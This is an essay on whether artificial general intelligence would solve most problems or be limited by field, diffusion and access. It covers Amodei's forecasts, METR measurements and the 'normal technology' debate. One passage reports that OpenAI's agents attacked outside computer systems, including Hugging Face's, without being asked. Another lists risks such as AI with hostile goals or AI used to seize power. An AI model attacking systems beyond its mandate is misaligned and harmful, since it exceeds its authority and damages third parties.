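# Would artificial general intelligence solve most problems, or be limited by field and by access?

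## The question and the terms it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can do. Several large companies are trying to build it. Some people expect it to cure disease, end poverty and solve most of the world's other problems. Others expect it to transform a few fields and leave the rest much as they are, or to benefit mainly those who can pay for it. There is some evidence for both views in existing AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists among AI's recent feats a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a well-known open problem about quantum computers. But few people who use AI pay for it, and most use it for simple tasks.

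That contrast involves three questions that the debate often treats as one: what AI will be able to do, which problems that ability can solve, and who will be able to use it. A machine-made proof is evidence about the first. It is weak evidence about whether AI could solve a problem like malaria, where a new drug also needs trials, factories and clinics, and it is no evidence about whether a clinic in a poor country could afford the drug. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made part of this distinction in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), where he asked how to distribute the benefits of such systems fairly and, as a separate question, how to share access to them.

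The panacea view is that sufficiently general AI would solve most of humanity's major problems. The domain-limit view is that AI will have large effects in some fields and small ones in others, however intelligent it is. The access-limit view is that price, scarcity and permission will determine who benefits. These views can overlap, since someone may believe that AI will cure most cancers but do little for housing, and that the cures will reach rich patients twenty years before poor ones.

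### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The definition doesn't specify whether physical work, such as building and nursing, counts. This matters because a system without a body cannot do those jobs, however intelligent it is. In *Our vision for the future of AGI*, OpenAI uses a looser phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system could fit that description and still perform poorly at paid work.

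Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, avoids the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI". His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can act over the internet, order materials and direct experiments. It also runs in millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, which is why Amodei calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". *The Adolescence of Technology* repeated the definition in January 2026. His definition requires more intelligence than OpenAI's and, unlike OpenAI's, includes quantity and speed. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Amodei thought such systems might arrive within one to two years.

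Other definitions are based on an AI's effect on the world, not on how it works or how it scores on a test. Transformative AI, for example, is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The economist Benjamin Jones sets the threshold at progress ten times faster than before.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), sort definitions of AGI by whether they refer to a system's impact, its internal workings or its behaviour in controlled tests. They put the definition in OpenAI's charter in the impact group and object that no laboratory test could show whether a system meets it, because it describes the state of the world. For example, they argue that whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people allow it to run large experiments on patients. They say people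 should not and will not allow this, so AI cannot fill that role at any level of capability. They also argue that Amodei's definition mixes capability (what a system can do when someone gives it a task) with power (what its surroundings let it change). Proving a theorem is a matter of capability, but ordering laboratory materials also depends on someone having opened an account for the AI and agreed to pay the bills.

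Kapoor and Narayanan's objection is a good reason to distrust any announcement that a company has "reached AGI". It is a weaker objection to the charter's definition as a description of a possible future. They grant that AI that outperformed all humans at most valuable work would unquestionably be impactful.

Whether a claim about AGI is true depends on how AGI is defined, so people could agree on every test score and still disagree about whether it exists. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser's September 2026 article in Scientific American, reports that OpenAI suggested AGI had arrived or was imminent with the release of its model Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI came years earlier, with the first large language models, because they could do an open-ended range of things nobody had trained them to do. On this account, generality is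 separate from skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the early language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, disagreed, arguing that a truly intelligent system should learn from far less text than a person would need, not from the whole internet.

The meaning of claims about the future also depends on the definition of AGI. "AGI will transform the economy" is true by definition, and therefore uninformative, if AGI means transformative AI. If AGI means a system that matches people on a broad set of tests, the claim is a forecast that could be wrong, and Kapoor and Narayanan think such a system would not transform the economy for decades. "AGI would speed up medical research" is easiest to defend if AGI means powerful AI, because Amodei's definition of that term includes the power to direct experiments.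 Someone who objects that regulators will not let AI run trials is then disputing whether powerful AI in that sense will exist, and may agree about what it would achieve.

OpenAI now uses the term "AGI" less. According to the blog post *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026), the principles the company published in April 2026 mention AGI twice, compared with twelve times in its charter.

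### How much the panacea claim promises

The claim that AGI would solve the world's problems has three versions. The strong version is that AGI would solve all major problems, and the moderate version is that it would solve most of them. The weak version is that it would greatly speed up progress on many problems, but would not necessarily solve any particular one.

A single counterexample would disprove the strong claim, and territorial disputes may provide one. Two countries that want the same territory may both have excellent advice and still want it. Genewein and colleagues take superintelligence seriously but do not make the strong claim. They write about AI more capable than large organisations of people, and they stress that such AI need not be omnipotent and might be unable to cure ageing or restore the planet's climate and biodiversity.

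Testing the moderate claim is harder because it requires a list of major problems and a rule for when one counts as solved. If a cure for tuberculosis existed but half of the patients could not get it, a biologist might call the problem solved, but a health minister probably would not. Much of the disagreement between the panacea view and the access-limit view depends on that rule.

The weak claim is about speed, so it can be stated in numbers. Amodei expects powerful AI to compress a century of scientific and social progress into five to ten years, or ten to twenty times the usual pace. He goes further on medicine and makes the moderate claim, since he expects cures for most diseases. He is more guarded about global inequality. He thinks AI could help reduce it, but that spreading the benefits fairly would take deliberate effort. Because he defends different strengths of the claim in different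 fields, an argument against the strong version would not refute most of his essay.

The time frame of a claim matters as much as its strength. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI's economic effects to unfold over decades, as electricity's did. Their view is consistent with the claim that AI will "eventually" speed up progress on many problems, but it conflicts sharply with the claim that this will happen "within ten years".

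### What models could do in late 2026

The best-known measure of AI ability on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* METR defines a task as a coherent, self-contained unit of work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are thus a one-hour task done a thousand times. For most tasks METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, *t*. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve for the probability of success:

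P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b* log *t*)))

Here *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to the model's results. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half, where *a* equals *b* log *t*. Task length is the time a person needs; the AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster. The 50% is an average, and success rates vary between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always solved around a third of the tasks near that length, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

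On METR's original plot, the length of task that the most capable models could complete doubled every four months. By May 2026 the models were becoming too capable for the test, and METR warned that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 20, describes abilities that are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

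The estimated growth rate of AI time horizons seems more reliable than the estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A tenfold gain is also harder at some horizon lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

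The larger doubt is whether the results carry over to ordinary work. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than an experienced employee would be. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The November update also included work that calls for judgment, on which the models did worse. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, Newsroom America reported, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the models were improving, and in a year the newest had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations.

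Evidence from real office work is consistent with this picture. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its own index of AI capabilities. The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use among their own staff. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived those forecasts from a different index of model ability, so the ratios partly reflect the conversion, but gaps this large are hard to attribute to conversion alone.

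The public models of late 2026 are not AGI by the standard of OpenAI's charter, or at least nobody has shown that they are. They have some of the abilities that Amodei listed in his definition of powerful AI, such as proving unsolved theorems, but they lack the breadth it also requires.

### From ability to use

A job usually contains many tasks, and a large problem contains many jobs. A bottleneck is a necessary step that stays slow or scarce and so limits the whole process. Suppose a drug needs two years of design and eight years of trials. If AI cuts the design to a day, the drug still takes about eight years, and only a change to the trials would shorten that noticeably.

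Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population or an economy, including the changes in work needed to use it. A hospital that buys an AI system for reading scans has to connect it to its records, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for a missed tumour. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to diffuse. One disagreement between the panacea and domain-limit views is whether AI must take as long.

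The remaining terms concern access. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Companies measure and bill the use of these models in tokens, small units of text that are often a short word or part of a longer one. A question about a recipe may use a few hundred tokens, while an AI agent that works on a program for hours can use millions, so two people using the same model can have very different bills. Most people never see a token price because they use a subscription tier, a free or paid plan that determines which models they can use and how much. Two people who tell a pollster that they use AI may therefore be using models a year apart in ability.

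Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Its developer cannot later raise the price or withdraw copies already made, but whoever runs the model must own or rent suitable hardware. Restricted release is the other extreme, where a developer gives a model only to chosen users because of security fears, a shortage of computing power or a government order. The developer may then refuse even those willing to pay.

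## The case that AGI would solve most problems

The best-known advocates of the view that AGI would solve most problems run companies that build AI or invest in it. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has held this view since at least 2010, when he pitched DeepMind to investors as a plan to solve intelligence and then "use it to solve everything else". He recalled at Stanford in June 2026 that the pitch had confused the investors but that he had meant it (McDowell, 2026).

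### What the advocates say AGI will solve

Taken literally, Hassabis's slogan is the strong version of the panacea claim, but his forecasts are narrower. In February 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that a "new golden era of discovery" would arrive in 10 to 15 years, with cures for major diseases, new materials for fusion or solar power and, eventually, travel to the stars. This forecast is closer to the moderate version, and almost everything on the list is a problem of science or engineering. He was bolder about dates in June 2025, when he said AGI would let people colonise the galaxy "beginning in 2030", according to *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (Wilkins, 2025).

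In 2025, TIME reported that Demis Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years. By June 2026 he was saying three to five years, and in October two to three, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese report on his interview with the Wall Street Journal. He expected the public to feel the benefits first in health, and he saw difficulties ahead but nothing impossible. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports his view that AGI could transform science, particularly physics, before other fields. In an earlier interview covered in heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he said that solving an existing conjecture would not be useful enough, because the benefit to humanity would come from new breakthroughs.

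Sam Altman has made a broader claim. In *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024), he wrote that fixing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering all of physics would eventually become commonplace. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he argued that intelligence and energy have long been the main limits on human progress, and that with plenty of both, and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. Good governance is a demanding condition, since bad governance is a large part of what keeps many countries poor.

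Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, has been the least specific. He told shareholders in June 2024 to expect AI 10,000 times smarter than people within ten years. At the White House in January 2025, where SoftBank and OpenAI announced the Stargate data-centre project, he said that superintelligence would solve problems nobody had thought people could solve. That sounds like the strong version of the claim, but he named no problem, so nobody could check the forecast.

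Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told an investment forum in Washington in November 2025 that AI and humanoid robots would eliminate poverty, and that work would become optional within 10 to 20 years. He repeated the main point at Davos in January 2026, describing AI and robotics as the way to give everyone a high standard of living. Musk relies on robots more than the others do, which helps his case because building things like houses takes physical work as well as intelligence. He also granted that electricity and materials would remain limited.

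All four have money at stake, as does Amodei. He wrote in 2024 that AI companies can come across as propagandists when they praise AI's benefits, and he gave this as one reason Anthropic had said little about those benefits. His essay is the most useful statement of the view because readers can check its argument.

### The argument in steps

Put together from these statements, the argument runs as follows.

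1. More skilled thinking would help with nearly every major problem. *(Premise.)*
2. Developers can copy an AGI as many times as they have computers for, and run the copies faster than people think. *(Premise.)*
3. The amount of skilled thinking available for any problem therefore rises enormously. *(Follows from 2.)*
4. Research is mostly skilled thinking, so AI can do much of it, including research on better AI. *(Follows from the definition of AGI.)*
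5. The other things that hold progress back, such as slow experiments, missing data and poor institutions, are themselves problems that thinking can reduce, through robots, instruments, simulation and better rules. *(Premise.)*
6. AI therefore finds workable solutions to most major problems. *(Follows from 1 to 5, given enough time.)*
7. AI systems do what people want, and people put the solutions to use. *(Premise, often unstated.)*
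8. Most major problems are therefore solved. *(Follows from 6 and 7.)*

The claim about copying has the best support. A copy of a program includes everything the original has learned, whereas every new surgeon has to train for years. Genewein and colleagues estimate how many copies there might be. Each year, computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of the algorithms by about 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective computing power by ten billion, enough to run more copies of each AI system running today than there are people on Earth. If spending stopped growing, the cost of a fixed piece of AI work would still fall about fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost a little under $1,000 in ten years. The trends may not last that long,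 and more capable models may need more computing power per task, but the argument would still hold with a smaller increase.

It is harder to judge whether more thinking would help with nearly everything, partly because "intelligence" has two meanings. It can mean the ability to achieve goals in general, which makes the premise true by definition. But nobody has shown that AGI would have that ability, since achieving a goal such as building a dam also takes cement, money, land and consent. Intelligence can also mean cognitive ability, of the kind that tests measure. AGI would have that, but the premise is then a substantial claim about the world, and the historical evidence for it is mixed. Human brains have not grown in the last 20,000 years, yet people can do far more because of tools, institutions and accumulated knowledge. An optimist can answer that people had to think of all those tools,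 and that a million more inventors would have thought of them sooner.

Automated AI research could make progress faster still, because each improvement in AI could speed up the research that produces the next, raising the growth rate itself. Genewein and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a simple mathematical model of this growth reaches infinity in finite time. They add that frictions in real systems usually flatten such a curve into an S long before that, and that nobody knows at what point this would happen for AI. Amodei expects AI to improve itself but gives this less weight than many optimists do. He thinks factors other than intelligence will limit what smarter AI achieves outside AI research, however quickly the AI improves.

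### Amodei's forecast

*Machines of Loving Grace* considers the first 5 to 10 years after powerful AI exists. Amodei asks how much faster each field would reach its goals if intelligence increased and nothing else did, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence". His analogy is an air force that has run out of planes, which gains little by hiring more pilots. He rejects two extreme views of this period. One is that superior intelligence would transform the world within days, which he thinks impossible because hardware and biological experiments take time. The other is that data and society limit progress so tightly that better intelligence would add very little.

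Amodei thinks the returns to intelligence are high in biology, the field he trained in. Biologists often object that AI can analyse data but cannot produce more or better data. Amodei replies that he means a virtual biologist, which designs experiments and has laboratory robots or people carry them out. He also argues that most progress in biology comes from a few tools and techniques, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR and mRNA vaccines. He estimates that there is about one such major discovery a year, and that together these discoveries account for perhaps more than half of all progress in the field.

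He believes a shortage of talent, rather than time or money, limits the rate of these discoveries, for three reasons. The same few researchers often make several of them. Many could have come earlier. For example, scientists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Many also began as small projects that few people thought promising. He adds that most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once. He concludes that powerful AI could increase the rate of discovery at least tenfold, which would give 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

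This evidence is suggestive, but each observation has another possible explanation. The same researchers may succeed repeatedly because early success brings them funding and good students. An idea that looks obvious in hindsight may have depended on cheap gene sequencing, which only became available later. Amodei chooses between these explanations based on his experience as a biologist, and he calls his conclusion a guess.

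Amodei does not predict a hundredfold acceleration, because some steps must happen in sequence. If a treatment needs six rounds of animal experiments and each round takes six months, it will take three years whether one scientist or a million AI copies work on it, though the copies could develop thousands of treatments in that time. For this reason he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one.

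For physical health, he expects reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, cures for most genetic disease, prevention of Alzheimer's and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He also thinks that cancer deaths and new cases could fall by 95% or more. He supports this by noting that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, but at that pace they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% fall would take almost 150 years. The lifespan forecast also extends a trend, the rise in life expectancy from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century. He acknowledges that this happened mainly because fewer children died, and preventing child deaths is a different task from slowing ageing. He also concedes that nobody could confirm a doubled lifespan within the ten years.

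He thinks AI could probably cure most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction. He expects progress from new drugs, from tools that measure and alter the activity of individual neurons, from computational neuroscience, and from better behavioural treatment, such as an AI coach. He is less sure about conditions that involve the structure of the brain, such as psychopathy and some intellectual disabilities.

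Amodei says he trusts AI to invent technologies more than he trusts it to reduce inequality or make economies grow, because those outcomes depend more on other people's choices, and corruption, weak institutions and suspicion of treatment hinder them. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in developing countries, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He writes that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa, where income per person is about $2,000, to China's current level in 5 to 10 years. Ten years at 20% would raise $2,000 to about $12,400, which is close to China's level, but five years would raise it only to about $5,000. Population growth would lower both figures.

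He does not forecast that AI will improve peace or government. He sees no strong reason to think it favours democracy, since it can also produce propaganda and carry out surveillance. He proposes that democracies gain a lead in AI and share its benefits with countries that join them, and he hopes AI might make courts fairer and public services easier to use. He expects people to stay valuable at work for a while by doing the parts of each job that AI does badly, but he thinks AI will later become so cheap and capable that the present economic system will stop making sense. He mentions a universal basic income as one part of an answer and says nobody has yet worked out the rest.

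### Five limits, and the way around them

Amodei names five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells grow and animals age at their own pace, and many experiments must wait for earlier ones.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and superintelligence might not help much until someone built a larger accelerator.
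- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so a vast increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments block many things that work technically, and Amodei's examples include nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and each bit of information that a computer erases costs a minimum amount of energy.

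He replies that intelligence is at first "heavily bottlenecked" by most of these limits but increasingly finds ways around them. AI might develop a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals. It might also speed up construction of the larger accelerator, improve the clinical trial system, or help create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. He does not expect the limits to vanish, and he treats physical laws as absolute. He cares most about how fast these changes happen and in what order.

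The reply is plausible, but the workarounds face the same limits. Regulators could accept a simulated human liver in place of an animal test only after its predictions had matched results in real livers, and collecting that evidence takes as long as the old tests did. Someone also has to pay for the accelerator and find a site for it. Gains from the workarounds would therefore come late in Amodei's 5 to 10 years, while most of his medical forecasts depend on getting them early. Economists have modelled how much a few slow steps can hold back a whole economy.

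Someone who expects more from AI could object that Amodei seems to assume its ability will stay near that of the best humans for a decade, although he expects it to keep improving. A far more intelligent system might get around the limits sooner. He would answer that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns, since no amount of it makes a mouse age faster.

Amodei is confident about disease but much less so about poverty and government. He assumes throughout that the dangers of AI have been avoided.

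### What Amodei has said since

Amodei took up that assumption in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where he asked what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared in one country in about 2027. He answered that they might have hostile goals, that terrorists might use them, that a dictator or company might use them to seize power, that they might cause mass unemployment, and that the speed of change might destabilise society. He still thought that careful action could overcome these risks and that a "hugely better world" lay beyond them. But he also called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation struggles to impose any limits on it (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

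In July he was among more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies who signed a statement on "pacing the frontier". The signers asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary, but did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Hassabis also called for "urgent action" before AGI arrives, according to the headline of TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*.

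By September, Amodei (2026) wanted an actual slowdown, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. OpenAI's agents had also attacked outside computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies and governments in democracies agree on standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democracies then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

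The same essay repeats that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. That period now starts in 2026, rather than with the arrival of powerful AI, as it did in 2024. If the forecast is right, a slowdown would delay a lot of medical progress, because each calendar year would bring about ten ordinary years' worth. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent making AI safe would be worth that delay.

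In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) maintains that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because a halt would forgo the benefits. He also proposes laws that include a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei also disclosed a delay in Anthropic's own training.

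The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei opens such essays by asserting AI's great potential without arguing for it. That fairly describes the 2026 openings, but the 2024 essay does argue for that potential, at least in biology. It is harder to say whether its argument shows that AI would solve problems.

### From a solution to a solved problem

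The case for the panacea view is weakest in moving from finding a solution to solving the problem. A new drug has to pass trials, be approved, be manufactured, be paid for, reach patients and be taken by them. If each of these six stages had a 90% chance of success, and the chances were independent, the drug would pass all six only 53% of the time. AI could improve the odds by supplying many drugs, so that one failure mattered less, but this would help less if every drug depended on the same weak health service.

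The trials alone could decide whether Amodei's timetable is possible. In 2024 he assumed that an excellent drug could get through the whole process in about a year, so researchers could make a few attempts within the 5 to 10 years. He was less optimistic in June 2026, when he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the US and European regulatory process, and that without reform AI would "jam or overload" that process. At that speed, a drug that AI discovered on its first day would miss a five-year deadline, and a second attempt after a failure would miss a ten-year one. His medical forecast therefore depends on much faster approval or much better drugs.

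Much better drugs would help, as Amodei argued in 2024. Many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, and a small effect is hard to detect. With the usual statistical standards, the number of patients needed in each of two groups is roughly

*n* ≈ 16 (σ / δ)²

where δ is the average difference the drug makes and σ is the spread between patients. A drug whose effect is a fifth of that spread needs about 400 patients per group. If the effect is as large as the spread, 16 are enough. Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators authorised after about nine months.

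A large effect speeds up the detection of a drug's benefits much more than the detection of its harms. However well the drug works, researchers must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. If a disease develops over decades, a strong effect does not shorten the wait for results unless regulators accept an early sign, such as a blood marker, in place of the final outcome. Amodei wants them to accept more such signs. The COVID-19 vaccines were a special case because governments paid in advance and the virus was so common that trials could measure protection within months.

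In the poorest countries, delivering treatments is a bigger obstacle than getting them approved. Delivery can succeed, as it did when a worldwide campaign eliminated smallpox in the 1970s, but many older treatments still do not reach everyone who needs them. Amodei himself estimates that perhaps half of AI's health benefits would reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. Judged by patients treated rather than cures found, AI would then be only half successful in the places with the most disease.

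The optimist's best reply is that AI could look for solutions that are easy to deliver. Malaria is hard to eradicate partly because patients need treatment each time they catch it, and Amodei points out that a vaccine given once would remove much of that work. Releasing genetically altered mosquitoes that wipe out their own species could remove even more, because it would take a few central decisions instead of millions of treatments. But those decisions would be contentious, since mosquitoes cross borders and a country that refused could not keep them out. Cheap clean energy is a better example, because people may adopt it to save money even if they don't care about the climate.

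The reply is weakest for problems of how people govern themselves. AI could advise a finance minister, but Amodei thinks governments will not and should not hand their economic policy to it. Even his proposals for faster drug approval depend on institutions that AI does not control. An AI system might draft the necessary law in an afternoon, but Congress would still have to pass it, which he says can take several years.

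## The case that AGI's effect would be limited to some fields

Better advice may not speed up Congress. People who hold the domain-limit view think the same is true of many other institutions, though they disagree about why. Some think institutions adopt any technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Others think intelligence has a limit, and that people are already near it in many fields. Still others think many problems persist because people want incompatible things, not because nobody has found a solution. Refuting one of these reasons would not refute the others.

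### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument from slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control and that will change society over decades. The term doesn't imply that AI is minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

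They divide the path from a technical advance to its benefits into three stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, innovation turns those methods into products, and diffusion spreads the products and changes how people work. Invention depends on hardware and money, and it slows when researchers crowd around popular ideas, as when most of them ignored neural networks for decades. Innovation is slow wherever a product has to learn from the real world and errors are costly. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving supplied better data, but this took over two decades because safety concerns limited how much driving could expand in each round.

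Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted most slowly where the stakes are highest. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as assessing criminal or insurance risk. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. For example, the hospital software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found.

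The main historical example for this case is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and the machines had to stand where the shafts could drive them. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which gained them little. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor. Without the shafts, factories could be lighter, single-storey buildings, and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Workers had more autonomy in these factories, so owners also had to change how they hired and trained people. These changes took experiment, and for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station opened, electricity hardly showed in the productivity statistics.

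If AI follows the same pattern, its effects will be uneven across fields for a long time. Language models have already made translation software almost trivial to build, while a hospital may need many years to reorganize its work around AI. But this argument is about timing, so it supports a limit by field only for the next few decades.

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI would not be a milestone in the way the atomic bomb was. The bomb made sense as a goal for the Manhattan Project because its explosion was unmistakable and it immediately affected world politics. They expect people to disagree about whether a system counts as AGI, and they expect courts and hospitals to work the same way the week after it arrives as the week before. Developers would still have to make the technology useful one domain at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor add that an industrial revolution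 takes more than steam power, since the Romans had steam power and did not industrialize.

### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

The strongest objection to the comparison with electric motors is that AI, unlike a motor, might be able to help a factory owner redesign the factory. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this objection in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he dismissed talk of slow diffusion as "cope", an excuse for models that lacked the abilities most jobs require. He borrowed the AI researcher Steven Byrnes's point that skilled immigrants join a new economy almost at once, and that AGI would be able to do whatever they do. Patel thought AGI would be even easier to take on than a person, because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and a company that had tested one copy would know what to expect from the next.

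This seems right for much office work but is less convincing for medicine, where an immigrant surgeon often has to pass new exams and retrain before operating. Immigrants also mostly fill existing jobs. A company that only put AI into its existing jobs would resemble the factory owner who bought an electric motor but kept the shafts. AGI could propose a better way to organise the company, probably better than a consultant's, but the managers would still need to try it for a while to find out whether it worked.

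The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, disagrees. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that the most aggressive adopters determine the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious. Hospitals may be slow to buy sepsis software, but the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. One co-author, a doctor, found the figure believable. The group also thinks that AI companies, governments and armed forces matter more than typical firms. AI companies are skilled users of AI and face little regulation, so they could build superintelligence quickly and then use it to help persuade officials to remove bureaucratic barriers.

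These points weaken the sepsis example, which comes from an earlier generation of AI, but they give less support to the claim that the largest benefits would come quickly. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan benefits the same day, but letting AI treat patients whom no doctor has time to see would require changes to licensing, insurance and negligence law.

The group also has a good reply about self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some with ten or twenty hours of practice, so AI didn't inherently need two decades. It took that long because of how much data it needed, and that amount could fall. But the developer also has to show that the car is safe. If human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, a new system would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse. A large fleet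 could cover that distance in months, once a government had allowed it onto the roads.

Narayanan has kept the framework in 2026 but concedes more about what AI can do. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said that AGI is already here in the sense that existing models could transform the economy without further improvement, as people removed the barriers over a couple of decades. Reliability is one of those barriers. If an agent with a 70% success rate always succeeds on the same tasks, a company can safely give it those tasks. If it instead fails at random on 30% of attempts at any task, it is useless for unsupervised work. Narayanan's team compared models that three leading companies had released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

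He allows that a sharp break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly building better AI), could make the framework wrong. There is now some evidence of a speed-up. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose in one year by as much as they would previously have risen in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the assessment and, before publication, removed the evidence METR had found most useful.

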